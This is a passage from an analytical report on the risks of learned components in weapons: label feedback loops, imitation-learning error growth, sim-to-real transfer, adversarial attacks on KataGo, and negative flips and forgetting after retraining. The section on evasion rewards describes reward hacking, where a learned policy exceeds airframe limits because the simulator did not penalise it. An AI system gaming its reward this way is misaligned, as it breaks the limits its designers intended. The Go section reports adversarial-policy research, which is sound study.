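Training labels can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a weapon's recogniser flags 100 vehicles as tanks, but 10 of them are tractors. The weapon attacks all 100, and the mission log records 100 tanks destroyed. If engineers train the next model on this log without checking it, the training data will include 10 pictures of tractors labelled "tank". Tanks that the recogniser missed never enter the log, so the next model can't learn from those mistakes.

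Testing the recogniser against the same log would hide the problem. It produced all 100 labels, so it agrees with them and appears to be right every time, although its true accuracy is 90 percent. Video of the strike may not show whether a label was correct, since a burning wreck can be hard to identify. Human analysts also make mistakes, but they are less likely to repeat the recogniser's errors if they label images without seeing its answers.

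### A loop through the enemy

The enemy's reaction creates another loop. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models predict share prices. A change in one model affects how its owner trades, which alters the prices the other model receives. On a battlefield, one army uses a recogniser to destroy uncovered tanks, the other covers its remaining tanks with nets, and the first retrains its recogniser on pictures of nets. The second army may then switch to decoys. Neither side can predict how well its next model will perform from its own data alone.

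This kind of loop can occur even if the enemy's tactics stay the same. An enemy might have 100 tanks, half of them under nets. A recogniser finds 90 percent of the uncovered tanks and 30 percent of those under nets, and the weapon destroys every tank the recogniser finds. In the first round, the recogniser finds 45 uncovered tanks and 15 under nets, or 60 percent of the total. Of the 5 uncovered tanks and 35 under nets that remain, it finds 4.5 + 10.5 = 15 on average in the second round, or 37.5 percent. The success rate drops by more than a third because the weapon has already destroyed most of the easy targets, even though the recogniser, the nets and the tactics have not changed.

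The same would happen with a recogniser based on templates. With a learned recogniser, the changed mix of targets also goes into the next training collection and alters the weights. This can help if the new images include correctly labelled tanks under nets. But if the images come only from successful strikes, they overrepresent the tanks that the old model could already find.

### Evidence from military data

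Both sides in the war in Ukraine use combat data to train AI, which could create such loops. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield supply Ukraine's training data. Systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month. If their detections influence where drones fly next, they also influence which images enter the training data. *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset for AI Training* (Militarnyi) reports that Russia's defence ministry gives drone developers data from combat use.

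This evidence does not show that a runaway loop has occurred in military data. The reports do not establish that either army uses unverified strikes as labels or lets a model's detections determine its later searches. The numerical evidence comes from mathematics and simulations of policing. The case for military loops therefore rests on the structure of these systems, and its strength depends on how armies choose search areas and check labels. Armies have little reason to publish that information.

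If a feedback loop exists, sharing data widely could spread its effects. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a collection of drone footage available to NATO and Ukrainian users. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can train models on Ukrainian data. A gap in the data caused by one army's search habits could affect weapons that another country builds.

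### Frozen interfaces, version control and independent labels

Engineers can limit entanglement most directly by freezing an interface, which means fixing what one part passes to the next. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a versioned copy of a signal and using it until someone has fully checked its replacement. In the fusion example, software could convert the new camera's readings to the old camera's scale. This works if the new camera reads 0.2 higher for every object. If it reads higher only for faint heat sources, subtracting a fixed amount won't restore the old readings, and restoring them fully would lose the improvement.

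Engineers can also keep the meaning of a score constant through calibration, which matches a model's confidence to how often it is right. If outputs scored 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time in both the old and the new version, the next part can use scores from either version in the same way. Wu and colleagues suggested calibration to reduce the harm from model changes, but did not test it. Two well-calibrated models can still make errors on different images, so a part that relied on the old pattern of errors may still go wrong.

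Version control records exactly which weights, training data, thresholds and sensor software a weapon used, so engineers can reproduce a failure and go back to an earlier combination. It does not prevent the parts from interacting. Access controls can prevent undeclared consumers by requiring permission to use a model's output. The British companies in Mukhina's account work inside a protected platform that the data cannot leave, but this does not show which systems later depend on the resulting models.

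Independent labelling breaks the loop from strikes to labels if the labellers do not see the model's answer and have other evidence, such as images from a different sensor. The test labels need the same independence. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure environment in which Ukrainian companies can both train and validate their algorithms. If the training and test images contained the same labelling mistake, a model that repeated it would score well.

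Correct labels do not help with places that nobody filmed. To address this gap, Sculley and colleagues propose using some randomisation or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. A commander could send 10 of every 100 flights to places chosen at random. With five in each sector, these flights would find an average of one vehicle a week in the north and two in the south. That is too few for a reliable weekly estimate, but after 20 weeks the totals would be about 20 and 40. However, some flights would search places where commanders expect to find little, which is hard to justify during a battle.

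Together, these measures bring a weapon closer to being nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. While all versions stay fixed, a change in training data cannot affect a weapon in the field. The parts become linked again whenever engineers install an update. Even with fixed versions, the sensors remain connected through the scene they both observe, so one decoy can mislead both.

Designers can keep the parts more separate by combining the sensor data later. In early fusion, one network receives the merged images. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system combines only their outputs. In *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) compared the two for spotting drones with visible and infrared cameras. Early fusion performed better, but it needs precisely aligned images, while late fusion also works when the cameras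 are out of alignment. The comparison used only 300 aligned images for training and 100 for validation.

Late fusion lets an engineer test each detector separately and see which one caused a wrong answer, but it still needs a rule to combine the detectors' answers. The weapon that fired at the heated decoy combined just two scores in a formula anyone could read, yet a better camera was enough to make it fire.

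## Learned control and errors that build on each other

A learned control policy partly determines which inputs it will receive. A steering error always changes the next input because it leaves the vehicle with a slightly different position and heading, whereas a recogniser's mislabelling of one camera frame may not affect the next. A small control mistake can therefore carry the vehicle into a state that never occurred in training. It is unclear whether any weapon in service flies under a learned control policy, but the US Air Force has tested several such policies in fighter aircraft.

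### Fixed gains and learned policies

A conventional controller is usually a short formula with a few numbers, called gains, that engineers choose. Suppose a drone is *x* metres off its path and corrects a fraction *k* of the error at each step, so the new error is *x* − *kx*. With a gain of *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 metres shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1.

If each correction turns out *g* times as strong as intended, the new error is *x* × (1 − *gk*), which keeps shrinking as long as *gk* is below 2. With *k* = 0.5, the corrections can be up to four times as strong as intended before the drone swings further and further from side to side. This factor of four is the controller's gain margin. Engineers can calculate it and other stability margins before the first flight, including a limit on delay. This controller still settles if it acts on readings two steps old, but not three steps old.

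A learned policy has no single *k*. Its response to an error of 1 metre may depend on speed, height and every other input. Engineers can calculate how strongly the network responds near one state, but the result may be different near another.

Engineers train a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record the actions of an expert, such as a human pilot or a slow but accurate planning program, and train the network to produce the same action in the same state. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is like training a recogniser, except that the label is an action such as "bank 20 degrees left" instead of an object such as "tank". In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator and receives a reward, such as points for surviving. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

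### How one steering error leads to another

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of how errors grow in imitation. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε* in the states the expert visits. The imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*. The bound grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can raise the penalty at every later step.

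A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a training method called DAgger. The expert flies first, and the network learns from the recording. The network then flies, and the expert gives the right action for each state the network reached. Engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat. If the network errs with probability *ε* in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately.

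A drone that receives 50 commands a second for 10 seconds has *T* = 500. With *ε* = 0.001, the bound for plain imitation is 500² × 0.001 = 250. With correction and *u* = 1, the bound is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The third column of the table shows an intermediate calculation, the average number of wrong steps for a vehicle that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers from its first error.

| Steps *T* | Bound for plain imitation, *T*²*ε* | Average wrong steps without recovery | Bound with correction, *Tε* |
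|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 250 | 107 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

These are worst-case bounds and do not predict how a particular drone will fly. At 1,000 steps, the bound for plain imitation equals the total error from getting every step wrong, so it rules nothing out. Many vehicles drift back towards their path after a small error, which makes the damage far smaller than in the worst case.

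The 0.5 is not guaranteed either. If one wrong action close to the ground causes a crash, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and correction no longer improves the bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training.

These bounds leave out the difficulty of copying an expert's steering. A policy choosing between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one choosing an angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a gap of 1 centimetre grows by 5 percent a step, it reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps and 173 metres after 200.

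The proof covers even systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. It involves two vehicles that respond differently to commands, each with an expert whose steering would destabilise the other vehicle. The recorded flights are not enough to determine which vehicle the learner has, so any policy the learner picks to imitate the expert would destabilise one of the two. Sending no commands would be safe with either vehicle, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

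The result applies to policies that respond smoothly and always give the same output for the same input, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways around it. Plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's flights are varied enough to include many small deviations and the recoveries from them. Policies that issue several commands at once also did better in the simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. In a weapon, however, issuing commands in groups delays the reaction to a moving target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour and carrying out 50 commands a second travels 4.4 metres without reacting to the target if it completes eight commands before using new readings.

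Every guided missile has a feedback loop, one of Perrow's eight features of complex systems, because it responds to the results of its own steering. This is true even of a missile that uses proportional navigation instead of a learned controller. With learned control, engineers can no longer use a formula to work out where the loop stops shrinking errors and starts enlarging them.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

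Reinforcement learning takes so many attempts and causes so many crashes that engineers do most of it in simulation. The policy then adapts to the simulator, including its errors.

The drone with the gain *k* shows how this can happen. In a simulator without delay, the best choice is *k* = 1, which removes any error in a single step, so training would arrive at that value. If the real drone acts on readings that are one step old, an error of 1 metre becomes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 over the next six steps, and the cycle then repeats. A lower gain of *k* = 0.5 would have scored worse in the simulator, but with it the real drone's error would shrink towards zero.

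The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's delay, wind, weight and other properties between runs, so that a policy can score well only by coping with all the variations. This can make a learned policy better at handling disturbances than a hand-tuned controller with fixed gains. If some drones have the one-step delay and others do not, a fixed gain has to suit both. With *k* = 0.5, a drone without the delay takes seven steps to reduce an error below 1 percent of its original size. A policy that also receives its recent commands and their effects can detect that there is no delay and correct the error in one step. It can adapt to gusts or a damaged rudder in the same way, provided that the training included something similar. Engineers can also write adaptive controllers by hand, so the advantage is only over controllers with fixed gains.

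A policy can also earn its reward in a way that nobody intended, even when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose an aircraft receives 100 points for evading a missile and loses 1 point for each second in which it exceeds its structural limits. A safe turn works 80 percent of the time and earns 80 points on average. A violent turn works 95 percent of the time but exceeds the limits for 5 seconds, so it earns 90 on average. Training will favour the violent turn unless the penalty is above 3 points a second.

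A US programme came close to this situation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AI agents consistently beat human pilots in simulated dogfights, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so a turn that would have broken a real aircraft could have counted towards a win. The programme added the rule before the live flights.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

That programme was DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE). Its agents were programs that chose an aircraft's manoeuvres, and they flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates their first flights to early December 2022. Parts of the agents may not have been learned, since *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the developers, describes using reinforcement learning "where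 appropriate".

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. The flights therefore tested a series of related programs, and a safe flight by one version was only partial evidence about the safety of the next.

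In September 2023, the AI-flown X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft's safety trip system let teams fly updated agents within hours without airworthiness problems. The programme's manager told reporters that asking who won missed the nuance of the tests (Breaking Defense, 2024), so the flights are better evidence of safe flying than of skill in combat.

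The next project, Have Remy, trained agents to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions run in hours. According to Aerospace America, the company built dozens of agents, trained them in simplified and randomised simulations, and moved the best to more realistic simulators. At least five agents then flew the X-62A against simulated missiles on about six flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took back control whenever an agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits.

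Most of the manoeuvres were what the pilots expected, but some were not standard evasion techniques. Once, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot watching the first second could easily have taken this for a mistake, though it was not necessarily one.

The participants agreed that the agents' skills had transferred from simulation to the aircraft, which the project set out to test. Lockheed Martin adds that engineers could reproduce the agents' real behaviour in the simulator, then develop and test corrections within hours. It is unclear how many rounds of correction and flight took place (The Aviationist, 2026). The results suggest that learned policies can work outside the simulator. They do not show that the agents handle disturbances better than a hand-tuned controller, because neither the company nor the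 participants described flying both under the same conditions.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, which would not be possible in a missile with a learned policy. The conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so conventional software presumably still keeps the aircraft stable while the agent flies it. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

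### Beating a superhuman Go program

The agents in Have Remy faced simulated missiles, and those in ACE faced cooperative pilots. Experiments with the board game Go suggest what could happen against an opponent who searches for weaknesses. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker, which loses to human amateurs, won 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

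The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding an area with a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often the estimate falls only one move before the capture. The loss builds up over many moves, each adding to a position that KataGo misjudges.

KataGo's developers then added examples of such positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and a defence of their own, in which they trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The search column in the table shows how many positions KataGo examined before each move.

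| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
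| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of network, and attacks with rings beat that too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because training a program only against its own style does little to make it explore others. An air-combat agent trained mainly against copies of itself could have the same weakness.

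The analogy has limits. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play huge numbers of games against a version that never changed. An enemy air force could do this only with a captured or stolen copy. A Go board has no sensor noise, and a pilot cannot place an aircraft wherever a trick requires it. The attack also worked poorly against other programs at first, winning 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

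A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player online. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move. A weapon policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each, so it has much less time to search.

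### Steering that changes what the recogniser sees

The Go programs failed as single components, but a weapon could also fail because a learned policy and a learned recogniser worsen each other's errors. Suppose engineers train a policy in a simulator that supplies the target's true position, and training favours steep dives because they are quicker. In the real weapon, the position comes from a recogniser trained mostly on views from shallow angles. Recognisers can be sensitive to such changes, as Shaya's radar tests showed. As the dive steepens, the recogniser places the target less accurately, the policy steers towards the wrong point, and the view moves even further from those in the recogniser's training data.

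Each part could have passed its own tests, so this is an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow describes. A conventional guidance law could also produce a steep dive, but engineers can calculate its angles beforehand and test the recogniser at each one. With a learned policy, they can record the angles it chooses in simulation, but this would miss any that arise only after the recogniser has made a mistake.

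The obvious precaution is to test the parts together, and tests on the X-62A have begun to do this with a real sensor. In April 2026, an agent intercepted another aircraft using live data from an infrared pod, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that tested safety rules for keeping agents within limits set by the user.

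Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The company does not say whether the pod's own tracking is learned, or whether any attempts failed. Even if none failed, the evidence is limited, because an agent that failed one time in ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of making 27 intercepts in a row.

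## Retraining and adaptation after a weapon is fielded

Test results for a learned component apply only to the set of weights that was tested. Engineers updated the X-62A's agents within hours, and an army at war has similar reasons to update a recogniser its troops already use. An update can correct old errors and introduce new ones. The chance of finding the new errors in time depends on who makes the update and how much data they have.

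### Four ways to treat a fielded model

An army can freeze a model, so each weapon keeps the weights the factory installed. It can also retrain the model periodically at a central site and send the new version to the whole fleet. Engineers near the front can tune a model on images their unit has just collected. A weapon could also learn during a mission by changing its own weights.

| Treatment | Who can test before use | What they can test |
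|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The manufacturer and the army | The exact version that troops will use |
| Central retraining | The central team | The new version, on both old and new images |
| Tuning near the front | Engineers on the spot | The new version, on a small and recent sample |
| Learning during a mission | Nobody can test the version that acts | Only the learning procedure, in simulation |

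Engineers near the front who test a tuned model on a small sample may learn almost nothing about whether to use it instead of the old one. Suppose they try it on 100 images, and it corrects five of the old model's errors but makes three new ones. If the two models are equally good overall and differ on eight images, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 73 percent of the time.

Central retraining is the best-documented form of adaptation. Ukraine's main collection of combat images belongs to a platform called Avengers AI Labs. Antoniuk reports that an agreement signed on 24 August 2026 made Britain the first foreign partner with access to it, for both training and testing models. More than 40 organisations have joined the Russian defence ministry's equivalent, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).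 These accounts do not cover how often either army replaces the models in weapons it has already issued, or what tests a new version must pass.

Evidence of learning during a mission is much weaker and is most likely to be found in electronic warfare. A traditional jammer looks up a hostile radio signal in a library and transmits a stored response, so engineers must analyse an unknown signal before the jammer can counter it. DARPA's research programmes BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, which began in the early 2010s, aimed to devise responses to unfamiliar signals in the field. These aims do not show that any jammer in service in 2025 or 2026 changes its weights in use.

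A jammer can adapt even when its weights are frozen. Its network can take the results of its last few transmissions as input and use them to choose the next one, much as a steering policy can detect a delay from the effects of its recent commands. Engineers can test such a network before it is fielded, because the same sequence of inputs always leads to the same output. If the weights change after launch, the response also depends on what the jammer has learned since then.

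### Models that go stale

A frozen model is the easiest to test, but its accuracy drops as the enemy and the surroundings change. The US Navy had this problem with the software that underwater drones use to detect threats such as mines. Alex Campbell of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by the software supplier Latent AI, said that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii, and that adversaries constantly change their tactics. Retraining and updating a model could take up to six months.

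The Navy responded with Project AMMO (Automatic Target Recognition using MLOps for Maritime Operations). MLOps refers to tools for training, tracking and releasing models. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in the autumn of 2023, the project cut the time for an update by 97 percent, to a few days. Domino Data Lab, one of five suppliers, quotes a participant who says the teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The retraining was central, but fast enough to resemble tuning near the front.

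Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 to continue developing, deploying and retraining models for the project, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A later deal with the company, worth $99.7 million, is meant to let the Navy's drones learn to detect unfamiliar mines in the Strait of Hormuz in days (Tom's Hardware, *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). The published figures cover speed, but not the accuracy of the updated models or how many objects a new version missed that the old one had found.

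Frequent retraining can limit the losses when an enemy alters its vehicles, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a recogniser finds 90 percent of unaltered vehicles and 30 percent of altered ones, and the enemy alters a tenth of its remaining unaltered vehicles each month. After six months without retraining, 53 percent of the vehicles are still unaltered, and the recogniser finds only 62 percent of all vehicles. With an update every five days, it always finds at least about 89 percent. This assumes that each update restores the 90 percent rate for all vehicles altered so far, which requires enough correctly labelled pictures of them. If the labels come from strikes whose targets nobody has verified, retraining can repeat the old model's mistakes.

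### Right answers that become wrong

An update can raise a model's accuracy and still break something that worked. Suppose an old recogniser is right on 900 of 1,000 test images, and its replacement is right on 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 50 errors and makes 30 new ones. These 30 are negative flips, images that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all the test images, here 30 / 1,000, or 3 percent. The two accuracy figures alone don't determine this rate, because a rise from 90 to 92 percent could involve anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips.

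The flips may also be concentrated in one kind of image. If 40 of the images show tanks under nets in snow, the old version might recognise 35 of them. If all 30 flips fell in this group, the new version would recognise only 5. For a unit fighting in snow, an update that improved the overall score would have cut the recognition rate for these tanks from 88 to 13 percent.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips on photographs from ImageNet. They trained an old and a new network for several kinds of update and compared their answers image by image. They also tried a remedy called focal distillation, which penalizes the new network during training for departing from the old network's scores. The penalty is six times as heavy on images the old network got right. The figures below are percentages, and the last column gives the result for the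 better of two versions of the remedy.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips | Negative flips with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Larger network of a similar design | 30.2 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Larger network of a different design | 30.2 | 22.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
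| Twice as many classes, tested on the old ones | 19.3 | 23.7 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The invented rate of 3 percent is lower than any rate in the table measured without the remedy, but it matches what Yan and colleagues found when they replaced AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152. The first row of the table is the most surprising, because neither the design nor the data had changed. Training starts from random weights, and many different sets of weights give about the same average error while getting different images wrong. Even when the researchers started from the same pretrained network and adapted it twice to a collection of plant and animal photographs, 7.8 percent of the answers were negative flips.

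Military recognisers may have lower rates than the networks in the study, which are now old. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, which gives a network many more ways to be wrong than a choice between a tank and a truck. Some loss in the last row was to be expected, because doubling the number of classes makes the task harder. But that row resembles a common military update, in which engineers teach a recogniser new types of vehicle, and the remedy helped least there.

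Focal distillation usually lowers accuracy slightly. With the larger network of a similar design, it raised the error rate from 25.9 to 26.3 percent. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and the new version worked better, cutting negative flips on the repeated training from 6.4 to 1.7 percent, but a small drone could hardly run 16 networks. Engineers also cannot find the flips simply by looking for images on which the model is unsure. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have higher estimated uncertainty, but this did not clearly separate them from the rest.

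Researchers have since extended the idea from ordinary accuracy to robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which an altered image that failed to fool the old model fools the new one. An enemy could therefore gain from retrying a camouflage pattern that had stopped working. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites work that applies the measure to new versions of language models.

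### Forgetting and underspecification

Negative flips can occur even when a new model has seen all the old training data. Forgetting is a more specific problem, in which training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from earlier ones. Suppose a recogniser computes

score = *w*₁ × heat + *w*₂ × flicker

and accepts a target when the score exceeds 0.6. The weights start at 1 and 0. A real tank has a heat of 1 and no flicker, so it scores 1. The enemy then fields decoys with cheap heaters, which have a heat of 1 and a flicker of 1. They also score 1, and the weapon attacks them.

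Engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of decoys alone, with a desired score of 0. Both inputs contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The decoy now scores 0, but a real tank scores 0.5, and the weapon no longer recognises it. If the engineers had mixed old pictures of tanks with the new pictures of decoys, training would have found weights of 1 and −1, which score both correctly.

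The usual precaution is therefore to keep the old data and train on it again, which is easier at a central site. Engineers near the front may have only the model and last week's images. Under Ukraine's arrangement with British companies, the data cannot leave the platform, which makes this problem harder to avoid when training elsewhere.

Training on all the old and new images may still not determine how a model behaves in new conditions. This problem, called underspecification, arises because many models fit the training data and score equally well on the test but rely on different features, so they behave differently when conditions change. The earlier fusion model with two length sensors is a simple example, since its versions behaved differently only when a sensor failed.

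D'Amour and colleagues (2020) showed the problem with much larger models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of the same image network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that look for diabetic eye disease had a similar pattern of results on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

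Engineers can repeat the training of a weapon's model on the same data, obtain the same test score and still release a version that performs worse with a damaged lens or in an unfamiliar region. They can reduce this risk by testing each version under such conditions, but they can test only the conditions they think of. A rule-based component does not change in this way, because reinstalling the same program gives the same behaviour.

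### Experience with an older version

Perrow's definition of interactive complexity includes the word "unfamiliar", and people become familiar with a system by using it. After some months, a drone crew may know that its recogniser confuses tractors with tanks at dusk. An update makes some of this knowledge outdated. In the worked example, the update doesn't change whether 920 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so most of the crew's experience remains valid, but the crew cannot tell which part.

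Retraining can make a model more accurate but also more dangerous. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 10 tractors as tanks, and the crew, expecting this, rejects 9 of them. The new version makes only 6 such errors, but with trucks, which the old version classified correctly, and the crew rejects only 2. The number of wrong attacks rises from 1 to 4. A new error on a case that the old version got right is called a negative flip, and on its own it is a component error. Here it interacts with a habit that the crew developed for good reasons, and neither the crew nor the engineers planned this interaction.

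Other software can adapt to a recogniser in the same way. Yan and colleagues note that classifiers are usually part of larger systems, and that developers seldom update the classifiers because a change can break the rest of the system.

Updates rarely reach every weapon at once. If a fleet contains three versions of the recogniser, two of the camera software and two of the tracker, there are 12 possible combinations. A team that tests only the newest version of each has tested one of them. A crew that moves to another unit may be given a drone that looks identical to its old one but makes different mistakes. One advantage of mixed versions is that fewer weapons make the same error at the same time.

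Conventional software updates also cause faults and leave fleets running mixed versions, but engineers can compare two versions of a written program line by line and tell the crew what has changed. Retraining may change nearly every weight in a model, and the crew could not learn from a list of those changes which vehicles to watch for.

Engineers can instead run both versions on recorded footage and review only the images on which the answers differ. In the worked example, these are the 80 images that only one version gets right, plus any that both get wrong in different ways. That leaves at most 130 of the 1,000 images to review, and the engineers don't need labels for the rest. They could then describe the new errors to crews, send the update to a few units first, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

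These checks take up some of the time that fast retraining is meant to save. Using the earlier figures, delaying an update by a month would reduce the share of vehicles found by 6 percentage points, and delaying it by a day would reduce it by about 0.2. A short comparison with the old version would therefore make little difference to the share found unless the enemy changes much faster than in this example. Keeping a model frozen for six months to avoid negative flips would reduce the share by 28 points, far more than the flip rates that Yan and colleagues measured, although a missed vehicle and a wrong attack are not equally serious.

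### What the rules require when a weapon changes

For comparison, regulated safety systems in civilian cars do not learn on the road, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of a UN document. Retraining produces a new version, and the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess it again before releasing it through a controlled update.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. When a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the directive requires new testing to check that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions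 Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan was still calling for an update of the definitions.

Retesting after each change fits central retraining best. It is hard to combine with learning during a mission, because each weight adjustment would produce a new, untested version. The directive also sets no limit on negative flips, so a retrained recogniser could pass a test of its safety features, such as breaking off an attack on command, and still fail to recognise vehicles it used to identify.

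In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changes its own criteria for identifying targets after launch would be difficult to defend under this standard. A retrained model could meet it if the army tests the new version and tells users how it differs from the previous one, but experience with the previous version would not be enough.

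Since 2024, a group of government experts has been drafting a shared text under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under a separate clause, they should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That clause would cover many cases of central retraining and tuning near the front.

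Both clauses leave gaps. A weapon could keep the parameter "attack only tanks" but learn to classify more vehicles as tanks, and it is unclear whether this would count as modifying the parameter. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the talks objected to the word "significantly". A few also argued that AI systems change continuously, so the text should require new training and technical support after each modification.

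In a later draft, the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and late changes by a few delegations, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey declared on the last day that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised, which suggests that a clause on mission parameters survived.

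According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day, the chair also said that the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A software update that lets a drone select and attack targets by itself could therefore make it fit that description, even if its hardware stayed the same.

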